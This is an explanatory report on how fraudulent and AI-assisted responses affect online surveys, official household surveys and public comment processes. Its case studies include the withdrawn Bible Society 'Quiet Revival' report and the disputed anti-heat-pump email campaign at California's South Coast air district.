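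Zhang and colleagues then used their five tests on about 900 respondents from seven platforms. The share who failed at least one test was 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five others, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which they reached through CloudResearch.

None of these teams could see what a respondent was doing in another window. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* by persuading 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took surveys on Prolific to donate their chat histories and Prolific records. The team looked for chats that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer. They found such help in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%) between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not rise over that period.

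| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues | Copying or pasting on one open question | 45% | not tested |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI help with open questions | 8% | 83.7% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Agents and other bots | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT help, per submission | 1% | not tested |

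### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in estimates comes from counting different things. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 68% of people had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The two figures are compatible because these people had each taken part in about 1,750 studies on average. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT use. The 1% figure is therefore more relevant to a researcher buying one survey, while a platform deciding whom to remove should focus on those 21 people.

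AI use also depends on the task, since people have more reason to open a chatbot for a page of open questions than for ticking boxes. Lin (2026) reviews the evidence in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* and finds that reported AI use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work. But about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with closed questions (choices, ratings or exact answers), which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover.

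Self-reports are a poor guide to how often people use AI on surveys. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% said they had used AI on open questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a survey of Prolific workers, 73% reported no AI use, and the rest mentioned only small language edits. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 workers directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI on a study. A method that hides each person's answer gave an estimate of 14.2%, close enough that shame alone doesn't explain the low number. But about 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as among the donors, the true share would be at least 43%. People may have forgotten using AI once in hundreds of surveys, or not thought of it as help.

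Differences between platforms are even larger, and Mechanical Turk is the worst in every comparison. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their respondents there came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that a few operators ran many accounts. None of their Prolific respondents did. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026. Surveys that don't use a panel and are open to anyone with the link are more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey of this kind, which a team advertised through clinics and social media in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 after the fourth, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them.

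Detection errors matter most when few respondents are agents. If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share they flagged in person, then a 6% failure rate on Prolific means that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. But people at home can look up an answer or paste a sentence, which they are unlikely to do in front of a research assistant. If that alone makes 6% of people fail, the same result means that no respondents were agents. On Mechanical Turk, the same two assumptions give estimates of 40% and 37%, so the uncertainty hardly matters there.

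Financial interest is the remaining possible explanation. Prolific paid for the study by Gordon and colleagues, built the detector it used, employs Gordon and one other author, and sells bot checks. In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), promised customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. He also cited the study's finding that a good respondent costs $8.26 on panels like his and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell other companies' respondents.

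According to Retraction Watch, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had. The test covered four commercial chatbots and one agent that Prolific had made itself, but no outsider's program built to evade the detector. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objected that outsiders could not check the tool because Prolific had not released it. Funding probably doesn't explain the low 1% figure, though. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Prolific's failure rate and that of the people they tested in person, and Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also got 1% using a different method.

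The 1% figure may be too low because the team saw only ChatGPT use, and three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. People who cheat heavily may also be less willing to share their chat histories, though those who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. But the study included only regular ChatGPT users, which pushes the rate up.

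### The argument between Westwood and his critics

Westwood and Samuel Frederick followed up the 2025 paper with a letter in the same journal, arguing that AI contamination was already substantial. Zhang and colleagues describe the letter's evidence as an initial audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues put the resulting rate at 4.4%.

Besides the complaint that Westwood ran his own agent on his own survey, Rothschild and colleagues made two objections to this audit. One was that they saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had first applied the usual measures to discourage and remove AI help, so the rate was probably higher than a careful researcher would face. The other was that Westwood and Frederick had not published the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis, so nobody could tell whether the rate reflected AI use or a flaw in the method.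 This second objection is the critics' strongest, and it is fair to raise about any percentage based on typing patterns.

They also complained that Westwood had withheld his code. According to his paper, he released the code that generates the answers and kept back only the scripts that submit them to a live survey, to prevent misuse. That choice is defensible, but it prevents outsiders from testing the part the two sides disagree about most.

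Westwood's best argument is that a low detection rate doesn't show that few agents are answering surveys, because a detector counts only the agents it catches. A few dozen undetected agents are enough to change the result of a close poll. One agent passed all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which supports him. But every agent built without knowledge of the tests failed, which supports his critics, because a real fraudster usually wouldn't know the tests either, provided researchers keep changing them.

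The critics' ties to Prolific give them a reason to want online panels to look safe, and Westwood has an interest in defending his own published claim. The two sides agreed more in interviews than in their papers. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common fraud probably still came from people rushing through surveys for the reward. Litman, the CloudResearch co-founder on the other side, said that agents could soon become a serious threat.

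Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because response times showed odd patterns. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared it with results from a similar task that people did offline, and showed that the patterns were not evidence of bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that such studies remain vulnerable to AI agents.

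### Pew's test of three screening methods

Pew's November 2024 opt-in survey, the one with the space station question, shows how well current screening removes fakes of any kind. Mercer compared three methods:

- **Trap questions.** Pew flagged anyone who said yes to at least one of four near-impossible claims.
- **Automated prescreening.** CloudResearch's Sentry system asks a few questions before the survey starts, checks whether the written answers make sense and inspects the respondent's device and location.
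- **Voter-file matching.** Pew asked for a name and address, looked for the person in a commercial database of registered voters, and discarded everyone it couldn't find.

Mercer measured the result by counting the respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions. Many of these questions asked about uncommon things, so hardly any honest person would say yes to that many.

| Method | Share flagged | Yes to 10 or more: all adults | Aged 18–29 | Hispanic |
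|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | – | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 2% or less | 2% or less |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 25% | 18% |

Trap questions and prescreening both remove people for saying yes too readily, so some of the improvement is automatic. The improvement was smaller on other measures. Inattentive respondents tend to pick whichever option comes first, and on a question about undocumented immigrants this shifted the result by 9 points. Trap questions reduced the shift to 4 points and prescreening reduced it to 5, while voter-file matching raised it to 14.

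Matching made things worse because it removed the half of the sample with fewer fakes and kept many of the fakes in the other half. Of the 51% of respondents who declined to give their details, only 3% said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them. A cautious person hesitates to give a stranger a home address, but someone who only wants the reward will type in whatever the form asks for. Many of those details matched a real voter, though not necessarily the person typing.

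Screening out bogus respondents made the election figures less accurate. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris had 48% each, close to the true result, a Trump win by about 2 points. After screening, Harris led by 3 points with trap questions, 6 with prescreening and 7 with voter-file matching. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had offset a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine respondents.

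The survey was done before browser agents were widely available. Pew classed about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated. Those answers had an obvious style, so Pew may have missed subtler ones. Trap questions worked best in Pew's test and reduced the sample the least, but they would not have stopped Westwood's agent, which answered every such question correctly.

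## Do the safeguards of official surveys keep fake answers out?

Official surveys select their respondents at random from a list of addresses, which keeps out people who would sign up many times for the money. Random selection doesn't stop a selected person from handing the form to an AI model, or an interviewer from inventing an interview. In a British dispute about churchgoing, researchers measured attendance in the same years with both random and opt-in samples, so the two methods can be compared directly.

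### The "Quiet Revival"

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, announced that young people were going back to church. Its report, *The Quiet Revival* (2025), relied on two online surveys by the polling company YouGov, of 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. Among 18- to 24-year-olds in England and Wales, the share who were Christian and went to church at least monthly had apparently risen from 4% to 16%, and among men of that age it had reached 21%. The claim got wide press coverage, and an MP cited it in Parliament.

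YouGov's respondents are volunteers who earn rewards for completing surveys. For each survey, the company selects a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age and sex. The British Social Attitudes survey, run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), instead draws addresses at random from the Post Office's list. That survey had found no Christian revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compares the two designs, but a second YouGov survey, for the British Election Study, complicates the comparison.

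| Survey | Sample | All adults | Young adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Bible Society | Opt-in | 8% (2018) to 12% (2024) | 4% to 16% (aged 18–24) |
| YouGov for the British Election Study | Opt-in | 8.0% (2015) to 6.6% (2024) | – |
| British Social Attitudes | Random | 12% (2018) to 9% (2024) | 8% to 6% (aged 18–34) |

The random survey is much smaller, with 648 respondents aged 18 to 34 in 2018 and 736 in 2024. The usual calculation gives a change of −2 points, plus or minus about 2.7, and weighting widens that margin somewhat. Even so, the survey is very unlikely to have missed the revival. If churchgoing had risen by 12 points among 18- to 24-year-olds and stayed level among people aged 25 to 34, the rate for the whole group would have risen by about 5 points.

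The British Social Attitudes survey moved from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires in 2020, which makes results from before and after the switch harder to compare. People may exaggerate their churchgoing more to an interviewer than in an online form. This could account for part of the fall in reported attendance since 2018. But the years after the switch are comparable with one another, and NatCen's *No revival in sight* puts weekly attendance among under-35s at 3% in 2021 and 4% in 2025, with no upward trend between. The fall was steepest among people aged 70 and over, from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025. Congregations may look younger because fewer older people attend.

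### How the finding was defended and withdrawn

In *Is there really a religious revival in England?*, David Voas, a sociologist of religion at University College London, compared the Bible Society's figures with the churches' own headcounts. The figures implied that attendance at Catholic mass had more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, but the Catholic bishops had counted 701,902 people at Sunday mass in 2019 and 554,913 in 2023. Voas also objected to the Bible Society's claim of a 1% margin of error, because that calculation is valid only for random samples.

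The campaigning charity Humanists UK asked YouGov why its two surveys disagreed. According to Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* (2025), the company blamed survey design and weighting. YouGov had weighted the election survey partly by interest in politics, and the Bible Society's survey by age and ethnicity together. Humanists UK also suspected that people with little interest in religion had given up partway through a long questionnaire about the Bible, leaving a more religious sample.

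The Bible Society and YouGov stood by the result into 2026. Christian Today's *YouGov to repeat ‘Quiet Revival’ study amid scrutiny* lists the protections YouGov cited, including identity checks, location tools and device fingerprinting, which recognises a phone or computer by its settings. Rhiannon McAleer, a co-author of the Bible Society's report, said her team had examined the answers to roughly 100 questions and found them consistent and credible. Consistency was weak evidence, since respondents pretending to be churchgoers can also give consistent answers.

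YouGov then reviewed the data with newer tools and found that some of its controls had not been working during the 2024 survey. These should have excluded people outside the UK, people who tried to answer more than once and people who answered carelessly. The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026. It had repeatedly asked YouGov for assurances about the data over 15 months, according to Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’* (2026). Outsiders could not check the data because the Bible Society, unlike NatCen, had not published its full dataset.

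YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* explains why fraud affected this survey more than others. The company had set quotas combining age and ethnicity to get enough young people from each ethnic group. Those groups have few genuine panel members, and fraudsters claim to belong to them because they expect more invitations and rewards. If a quota requires 60 people, only 40 genuine members reply, and fraudsters take the other 20 places, a third of that group is fake, even if fakes are rare in the panel as a whole.

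YouGov has not published the number of fraudulent respondents, and says it can't work out the full effect because some of its newer checks can't be applied to old data. Under the formula for fake answers, if the true rate among 18- to 24-year-olds was still 4%, a reported 16% would require 12.5% of respondents in that age group to be fake if every fake claimed to be a churchgoer, and 26% if half did. For all adults, the rise from 8% to 12% would require only about 4% or 10% under the same two assumptions. Fraud may not explain the whole rise, since the weighting and the long questionnaire could also have contributed.

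Nobody has shown that AI produced the fraudulent answers, and YouGov's account doesn't mention AI. John Curtice, a polling expert at the University of Strathclyde, warned after the withdrawal that bots and AI were making opt-in surveys less accurate. Chris Curtis, who has worked for YouGov, described a more ordinary kind of fraud in which one person controls many fake or partly automated accounts. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) reports both views. Curtis added that many other companies would not have bothered with the controls that YouGov forgot to switch on.

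The Bible Society still maintains that something real is happening. It points to rising Bible sales and adult baptisms, and to a 2024 Pew survey in which young British Christians attended church more often than older ones. NatCen found the same pattern in its own data, but the gap was 6 points instead of 16, and it was about as large before the pandemic.

YouGov promised to repeat the survey, with fieldwork by early summer 2026. Paul Williams, the Bible Society's chief executive, told the blog Psephizo (*What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*) that it would use the 2024 method with all the safeguards in place. The charity also planned random-sample surveys with other companies and hoped to report in the autumn. No results had appeared by early December 2026. If YouGov's second survey shows no rise, the missing controls will look like the main cause of the rise in the first, though churchgoing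 could also have changed since 2024.

### Why mass fraud fails against a random sample

Pew Research Center estimates that a cheat could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys but only $22 from Pew's own. Both figures depend on how many surveys one person can take. A member of Pew's panel has one account, receives fewer than two surveys a month and earns an average of $11 for each.

The $30,000 figure is deliberately extreme, since a platform would probably notice an account that took 200 surveys a day. But five bot accounts that each took ten one-dollar surveys a day would still earn $1,500 a month, 68 times what the panel member earns.

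Pew's panel pays more per survey, so the protection comes from the limit on accounts and invitations. The agent that passed all of Zhang and colleagues' tests costs $6.23 per run and would make a profit of nearly $5 on a Pew survey, but its owner could do this only twice a month.

The limit also works against someone who wants to change a result rather than earn money. Seventeen extra answers could reverse the close poll described earlier, but the attacker would need 17 selected households. The American Community Survey picks about one home in 40 each year, so a person with one address can expect a form about once in 40 years. The attacker can't sign up to take part, but could try to steal other people's invitations or break into the survey's computers.

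SSRS, a US company that sells access to a random panel, gave the same questionnaire to its own panel and to an opt-in sample. About 7% of the opt-in respondents said they received workers' compensation, Social Security and food assistance all at once, a combination that almost nobody has. In the random panel, no more than 1% failed this income check or any other check. The panel's low failure rate on two of the checks is weak evidence, because SSRS set their thresholds so that about 1% of its own panel would fail. The income check and a question whose true answer is always no don't have this problem.

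The company then trained a program on the random panel's answers to recognise normal combinations of answers, and removed opt-in respondents whose combinations were more unusual than those of 99% of the panel. The share of opt-in respondents claiming all three benefits fell from 7% to 3%. Training the program on the opt-in sample alone worked much less well, because fake answers don't look unusual when there are enough of them.

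### When the selected person lets AI answer

A random sample reflects the population's habits as well as its opinions. If one person in 10,000 is a professional survey cheat, about one in 10,000 of the people selected will be too. But if one person in 20 routinely has a chatbot fill in official forms, about one in 20 of the people selected will have that habit, and drawing more addresses won't reduce that share.

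In their July 2026 analysis, Johnson and Williams describe two reasons why someone might submit AI-generated survey answers. A person legally required to respond could have an AI model invent the answers to get the task over with, and others could use AI to flood a survey and collect its rewards. Flooding is unlikely when a survey sends one access code to each selected address. But the safeguards leave a gap for people who are required to respond, because some of them don't want to take part, and a false form that passes the checks stops the reminders and visits just as an honest one would.

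How much harm this does depends on the question and on what the software knows. An agent with access to someone's payslips and lease may report their income and rent correctly. One that knows nothing will guess, and its guesses will probably resemble a typical household. Suppose that 5% of households do this in a survey where 10% of people care for a sick relative, and that the invented forms mention such care only 2% of the time. The reported rate would be

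0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 2% = 9.6%

Bogus respondents who take surveys for rewards tend to answer yes, which makes rare things look common. Invented forms of this kind would make rare things look even rarer, so a check that counts implausible yes answers would miss these forms.

Checking answers against tax and benefit records would expose a made-up salary or child, but no such records exist for unpaid care, job searches or back pain, so governments need surveys to measure them.

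### Interviewers who invent interviews

A respondent can usually contaminate only one household's record, but an interviewer can contaminate dozens. Survey managers call inventing interviews "curbstoning", after the image of an interviewer filling in forms while sitting on the kerb. Interviewers have done this for as long as they have been paid by the interview or had quotas.

Supervisors have two main ways of catching made-up interviews. The first is to look for odd patterns, such as interviews that finish too quickly or a batch of households with similar answers. An interviewer making up 30 families tends to repeat favourite ages and stock phrases. A language model can supply 30 different families whose ages, jobs and written comments fit together, so this method will probably become less effective. The model's families may still be too typical, as the answers of Westwood's agent were in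 the experiment on military strikes, but nobody would see that in a single form.

The second check is to call back some of the households. AI makes no difference here, because the check doesn't depend on the quality of the invented answers. Suppose an interviewer hands in 50 interviews, 10 of them invented, and the supervisor rechecks some at random. The chance of picking at least one invented interview is about 69% with five rechecks and about 92% with ten. These figures assume that the households can be reached and remember the visit. Each recheck also takes staff time, and agencies with shrinking workforces have less of it.

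### Incentives and falling response rates

Response rates are falling for all kinds of surveys. Statistics Poland's *AI, household surveys and new statistical agenda* describes the decline as a global challenge, and it has hurt both the Current Population Survey in the US and the Labour Force Survey in the UK. Johnson and Williams attribute it partly to privacy worries and the growth of unwanted calls. They add that automated AI calls and messages, many of them fraudulent, make people less likely to believe that a genuine government request is real.

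Agencies can offer money to bring the numbers back up, but money also appeals to people who want the reward and don't care about the questions. The share of such people among respondents depends on how readily they reply compared with everyone else. If *f* is their share of the population, *r*<sub>c</sub> their response rate and *r*<sub>h</sub> the response rate of everyone else, their share of the sample is

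*f*·*r*<sub>c</sub> ÷ (*f*·*r*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *f*)·*r*<sub>h</sub>)

Suppose that one person in 200 would answer anything for money without reading it. If 70% of other people respond, these careless people make up at most 0.7% of the sample, even if they all respond. If only 2.5% of other people respond and a quarter of the careless ones do, they make up 4.8%. A low response rate therefore weakens the protection that random selection gives.

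There is little sign so far of fake answers in surveys that recruit people at random. In the 2019 comparison by Kennedy and colleagues, only 1% of respondents from random address samples were bogus, although most people invited to such panels decline. SSRS found similar results in its random panel. Both teams were looking for careless answers, though, so a language model that answered sensibly would have passed.

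### The argument over random samples

In July, Enns and Marshall (2026) argued in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection is no longer a good indicator of a survey's accuracy. Both work for the survey company Verasight, as they disclose in the first sentence. Verasight sells both random and opt-in samples, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that the cheaper opt-in samples are respectable.

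A random sample represents the population only if the people who respond resemble those who don't. In the 1990s, 36% of people contacted by telephone pollsters took part. For recent polls by organisations such as Pew and the New York Times, the figure is between 1.6% and 3.4%, once the calculation includes everyone who declined to join the panel. Enns and Marshall think it very unlikely that the two or three people in a hundred who respond resemble the rest.

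Their main evidence comes from elections. A random-sample survey that Enns ran in October 2020 overstated Joe Biden's lead by more than 16 points. In an analysis of 355 polls from the last two months of that campaign, all 81 that used random samples overestimated Biden's vote share. If the errors had been due to chance alone, about half of those polls should have underestimated it. Even the American National Election Study, an academic survey with a response rate of 36.7%, had too few Trump supporters.

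The evidence from 2024, which Enns and Marshall report in an endnote, is more mixed. Random-sample polls were 0.9 points more accurate than other polls. The other polls were a point more accurate only when the comparison was limited to pollsters that disclose their methods or archive their data. That is a reasonable group to study, but the cheapest opt-in samples won't necessarily come from it.

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had argued the opposite in February. In *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) say that random samples are consistently more accurate and that their errors are measurable and bounded. NORC also has a commercial interest, since it sells a random panel, AmeriSpeak, which Dutwin runs. Enns and Marshall reply that the newest data in the main review Bilgen and Dutwin cite are from 2012, when response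 rates were several times higher. A 2021 comparison by Pew found that random samples did well on most of 28 benchmarks, but Enns and Marshall object that its opt-in samples used crude quotas.

NORC's case is strongest on verifying identity. Its staff have met half of AmeriSpeak's members in person and spoken to another quarter by phone, so an invented person would have trouble joining. Its figures for fraud in other surveys are less convincing. Bilgen and Dutwin say that many opt-in surveys receive more answers from bots and AI agents than from people, and cite a survey of beekeepers in which 4% of 2,622 responses were legitimate. Several of their worst examples come from surveys that recruited through social media, and the best commercial panels do far better.

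NORC is also wrong to call the errors of random samples bounded, at least in any useful sense. Sampling error is measurable, but the error from missing answers isn't. A worst-case calculation by the economist Charles Manski shows this. If half of respondents say yes to a question, the lowest possible figure for the whole population comes from assuming that every non-respondent would have said no, and the highest from assuming that they all would have said yes.

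| Survey | Response rate | Possible range if 50% of respondents say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2026 census | 98.4% | 49% to 51% |
| US Current Population Survey, November 2025 | 64% | 32% to 68% |
| American National Election Study, 2020 | 36.7% | 18% to 82% |
| A typical random-sample opinion poll | 2.5% | 1% to 99% |

The extremes in the table are implausible, and weighting usually brings the estimate much closer to the truth than the table suggests. But when a poll has a 2.5% response rate, nearly all of the confidence in its result comes from assumptions about the people who didn't answer, rather than from the answers, as in a census.

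Verasight's criticism therefore applies fully to opinion polls but only partly to official statistics. Among official surveys, it applies most to those whose response rates have collapsed, such as the Labour Force Survey, where the rate fell below 20%. Pew concedes that opt-in polls may do as well as random-sample polls on questions such as presidential approval, but this doesn't change the calculations about mass fraud. Enns and Marshall show that random samples can be skewed by the people they miss, but not that they let in fake respondents.

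### No measurement of AI answers in official surveys

No published study has measured how many answers in a census or an official household survey come from AI. Johnson and Williams give no figure. Enns and Marshall observe that NORC cites no study of AI fraud in random samples of any kind, and they are right that its prevalence in those samples is therefore unknown. Pew bases its confidence on the design of its panel, which is a good reason to rule out mass fraud but provides little evidence about members who consult a chatbot.

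NORC has a tool that could help detect AI answers. *Detecting AI Responses in Survey Data* (Sepulvado, 2025) describes how NORC researchers asked AmeriSpeak members and several language models the same open questions, then trained a program to tell the answers apart. The program was right more than 99% of the time, but NORC has not published the share of AI answers it finds in real surveys.

False alarms would be a problem here too if AI answers are rare. In a survey of 10,000 people, 100 of whom used AI, a detector that caught 99% of AI answers and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would flag 99 people who used AI and 99 who didn't. An agency could still estimate how many people used AI, but it couldn't tell which half of the flagged records to discard.

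Official questionnaires also provide less text in which to detect AI use. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers to open questions were longer and more detailed than other answers, but a census mostly asks for dates, numbers and ticks. They recommend asking respondents whether they used AI and recording how they type. An agency could do both on an online form, though someone who used a chatbot to avoid a legal duty has a good reason to deny it.

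## What happens when AI writes to a public consultation?

A public consultation is meant to let anyone write in, so its organisers can't select respondents the way an official survey does. Companies and campaign groups have long arranged for thousands of people to send the same letter, and some have sent letters in the names of people who knew nothing about them. Generative AI makes it easy to word every letter differently, which removes the simplest way of spotting a campaign.

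### Why comments aren't votes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US federal agencies make rules. After inviting comments on a draft, an agency must explain the rule it adopts. Courts have interpreted this to mean that the agency must answer every significant comment, meaning one that, if correct, would give the agency a reason to change the rule. If the agency ignores such a comment, a court may set the rule aside.

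Suppose an agency proposes a limit on how much water dishwashers can use. An engineer sends test results showing that machines can't rinse off a common detergent within that limit, and 10,000 people write that they like their dishwashers as they are. The agency has to answer the engineer with evidence, but it can answer the other 10,000 in one paragraph. It still has to answer the engineer with evidence if the engineer used AI to write the letter, as long as the test results are genuine.

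In principle, a million fake copies of an argument should have no more effect than one. Fake evidence is more dangerous because an invented study or an invented account of an injury can look like a significant point, and staff have to spend time finding out that it is false.

The number of comments matters more when elected politicians make the decision. A city or county board can usually vote a proposal down without answering each argument. Its members also depend on voters for their seats, so thousands of emails from apparent constituents matter to them, whatever arguments the emails contain.

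### Net neutrality and Medicaid

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The proposal received about 22 million comments. Pew Research Center found that only 6% of them were unique, and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second.

New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments sent to the FCC's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to take part. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal had used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. Neither effort required a language model. The FCC's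 chairman said that the number of comments mattered less than their substance, and the commission repealed the rules.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal website that was taking views on a change Idaho wanted to make to Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. He generated them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which he had trained on old comments about Medicaid. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) reports that people shown a mixture of human and machine-written comments identified them correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew his comments.

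Investigators could spot many of the 2017 fakes because the same text appeared repeatedly. Weiss's comments did not repeat text this way, and he generated them with a model far weaker than any current chatbot.

### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set targets for the electric share of manufacturers' sales, 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged fees of $50 to $500 on gas appliances. The agency estimated that cleaner air would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

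Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy campaign software it advertises as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

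Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* quotes a sponsored article in which Klink said CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". Klink is a consultant who was advertising his services, so he had good reason to say this. Agency insiders also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Their account is better evidence, though they were not the ones voting.

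The board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against the rules. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had warned the board that he would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents were worried about cost. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) judged that these speakers were all real. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails or any of the other pressures could have been decisive.

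Nobody outside CiviClick knows whether or how it used AI in the campaign. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. He told Takemura that it didn't use AI tools in this case, although it offers clients AI that personalises messages. If half a million people received a request, 20,000 emails would mean a 4% response rate. That is plausible for people already on a list of advocates who only have to click a button, so the volume alone doesn't prove forgery.

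Other details look worse. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, which suggests that nobody who understood the issue had read the email before it went out. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, though this could be innocent, since a campaign platform may send mail on its users' behalf.

Later accounts claimed more than the evidence supports. The reprint's headline says that AI-generated comments swayed the decision, but the article itself says it isn't clear how AI was used. A coalition of California local governments told legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 emails and that many of the people contacted didn't know about them.

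### Three denials out of five

According to Takemura, the agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency said, correctly, that five replies were too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

Suppose first that the five were a random sample of all the names. If only 15% of the emails were forged, the chance of getting three or more denials in five replies would be about one in 40. If 95% were forged, the chance of getting three or fewer would also be about one in 40. Statisticians usually rule out values outside this range, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 forgeries among 20,000 emails.

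The five replies were not a random sample, because 167 people didn't reply. If all 167 had sent their letters, 3 of the 172 letters were forged, or about 2%. If none had, 170 were forged, or 99%. People whose names had been stolen may have been angry enough to reply, or may have deleted a puzzling message as spam, so the five replies could overstate or understate the share of forged letters.

A statistical agency could get a useful answer with methods it already uses to check a census:

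1. **Fix the list.** Save every email with its sending address, time and full text, and group near-identical ones. This list is the sampling frame.
2. **Draw a random sample.** Choose 500 emails, taking some from each group, so that one suspicious batch doesn't dominate.
3. **Use independent contact details.** Look up each person's postal address and phone number elsewhere, since a forger could have invented the ones in the email. Record the people who can't be found as a separate result.
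4. **Ask a neutral question.** Show people a copy of the letter and ask whether they sent it or let somebody send it for them. Don't mention fraud.
5. **Follow up.** Write again, then phone, then visit.
6. **Measure forgetting.** Put the same question to people who certainly did write to the agency, such as those who also spoke at the meeting.

Suppose that 400 of the 500 people reply and 240 of them deny sending the letter. The agency would estimate that 60% of the letters were forged, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If all 100 people who didn't reply sent their letters, the share of forgeries in the sample is 48%, and if none of them did, it is 68%. So the agency would know that at least about half the letters were forged.

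The last step corrects for people who clicked a button months ago and no longer remember. If *d* is the share who deny sending a letter and *m* is the share of genuine senders who forget, then

share forged = (*d* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

With 60% denying and 10% forgetting, the share forged is about 56%.

A board that has to vote next week could run a quicker check by phoning randomly chosen senders. If a tenth of the emails were forged, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 people to answer would deny sending the email. A denial wouldn't show how many emails were forged, but it would give members a reason not to rely on the count.

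To find out whether AI wrote the letters, an investigator would need the company's records of its templates, what its software generated and who clicked to approve each message, because a survey of senders can't show this. A prosecutor can demand those records, but an air district probably can't. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun.

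### The Bay Area letters

A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district plans to phase out gas water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied sending letters submitted in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, was Speak4's client. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Speak4 sent at least 85 of the letters and that the district's staff recommended in spring 2026 that the board delay the rule by a year.

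Chevron, a council member, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't say what the money was for, and some of the disputed emails date from 2025, so the payment doesn't show that Chevron paid for them. The small number of emails is more worrying than the money, because a board is bound to notice 20,000 emails, while 85 look like ordinary local concern.

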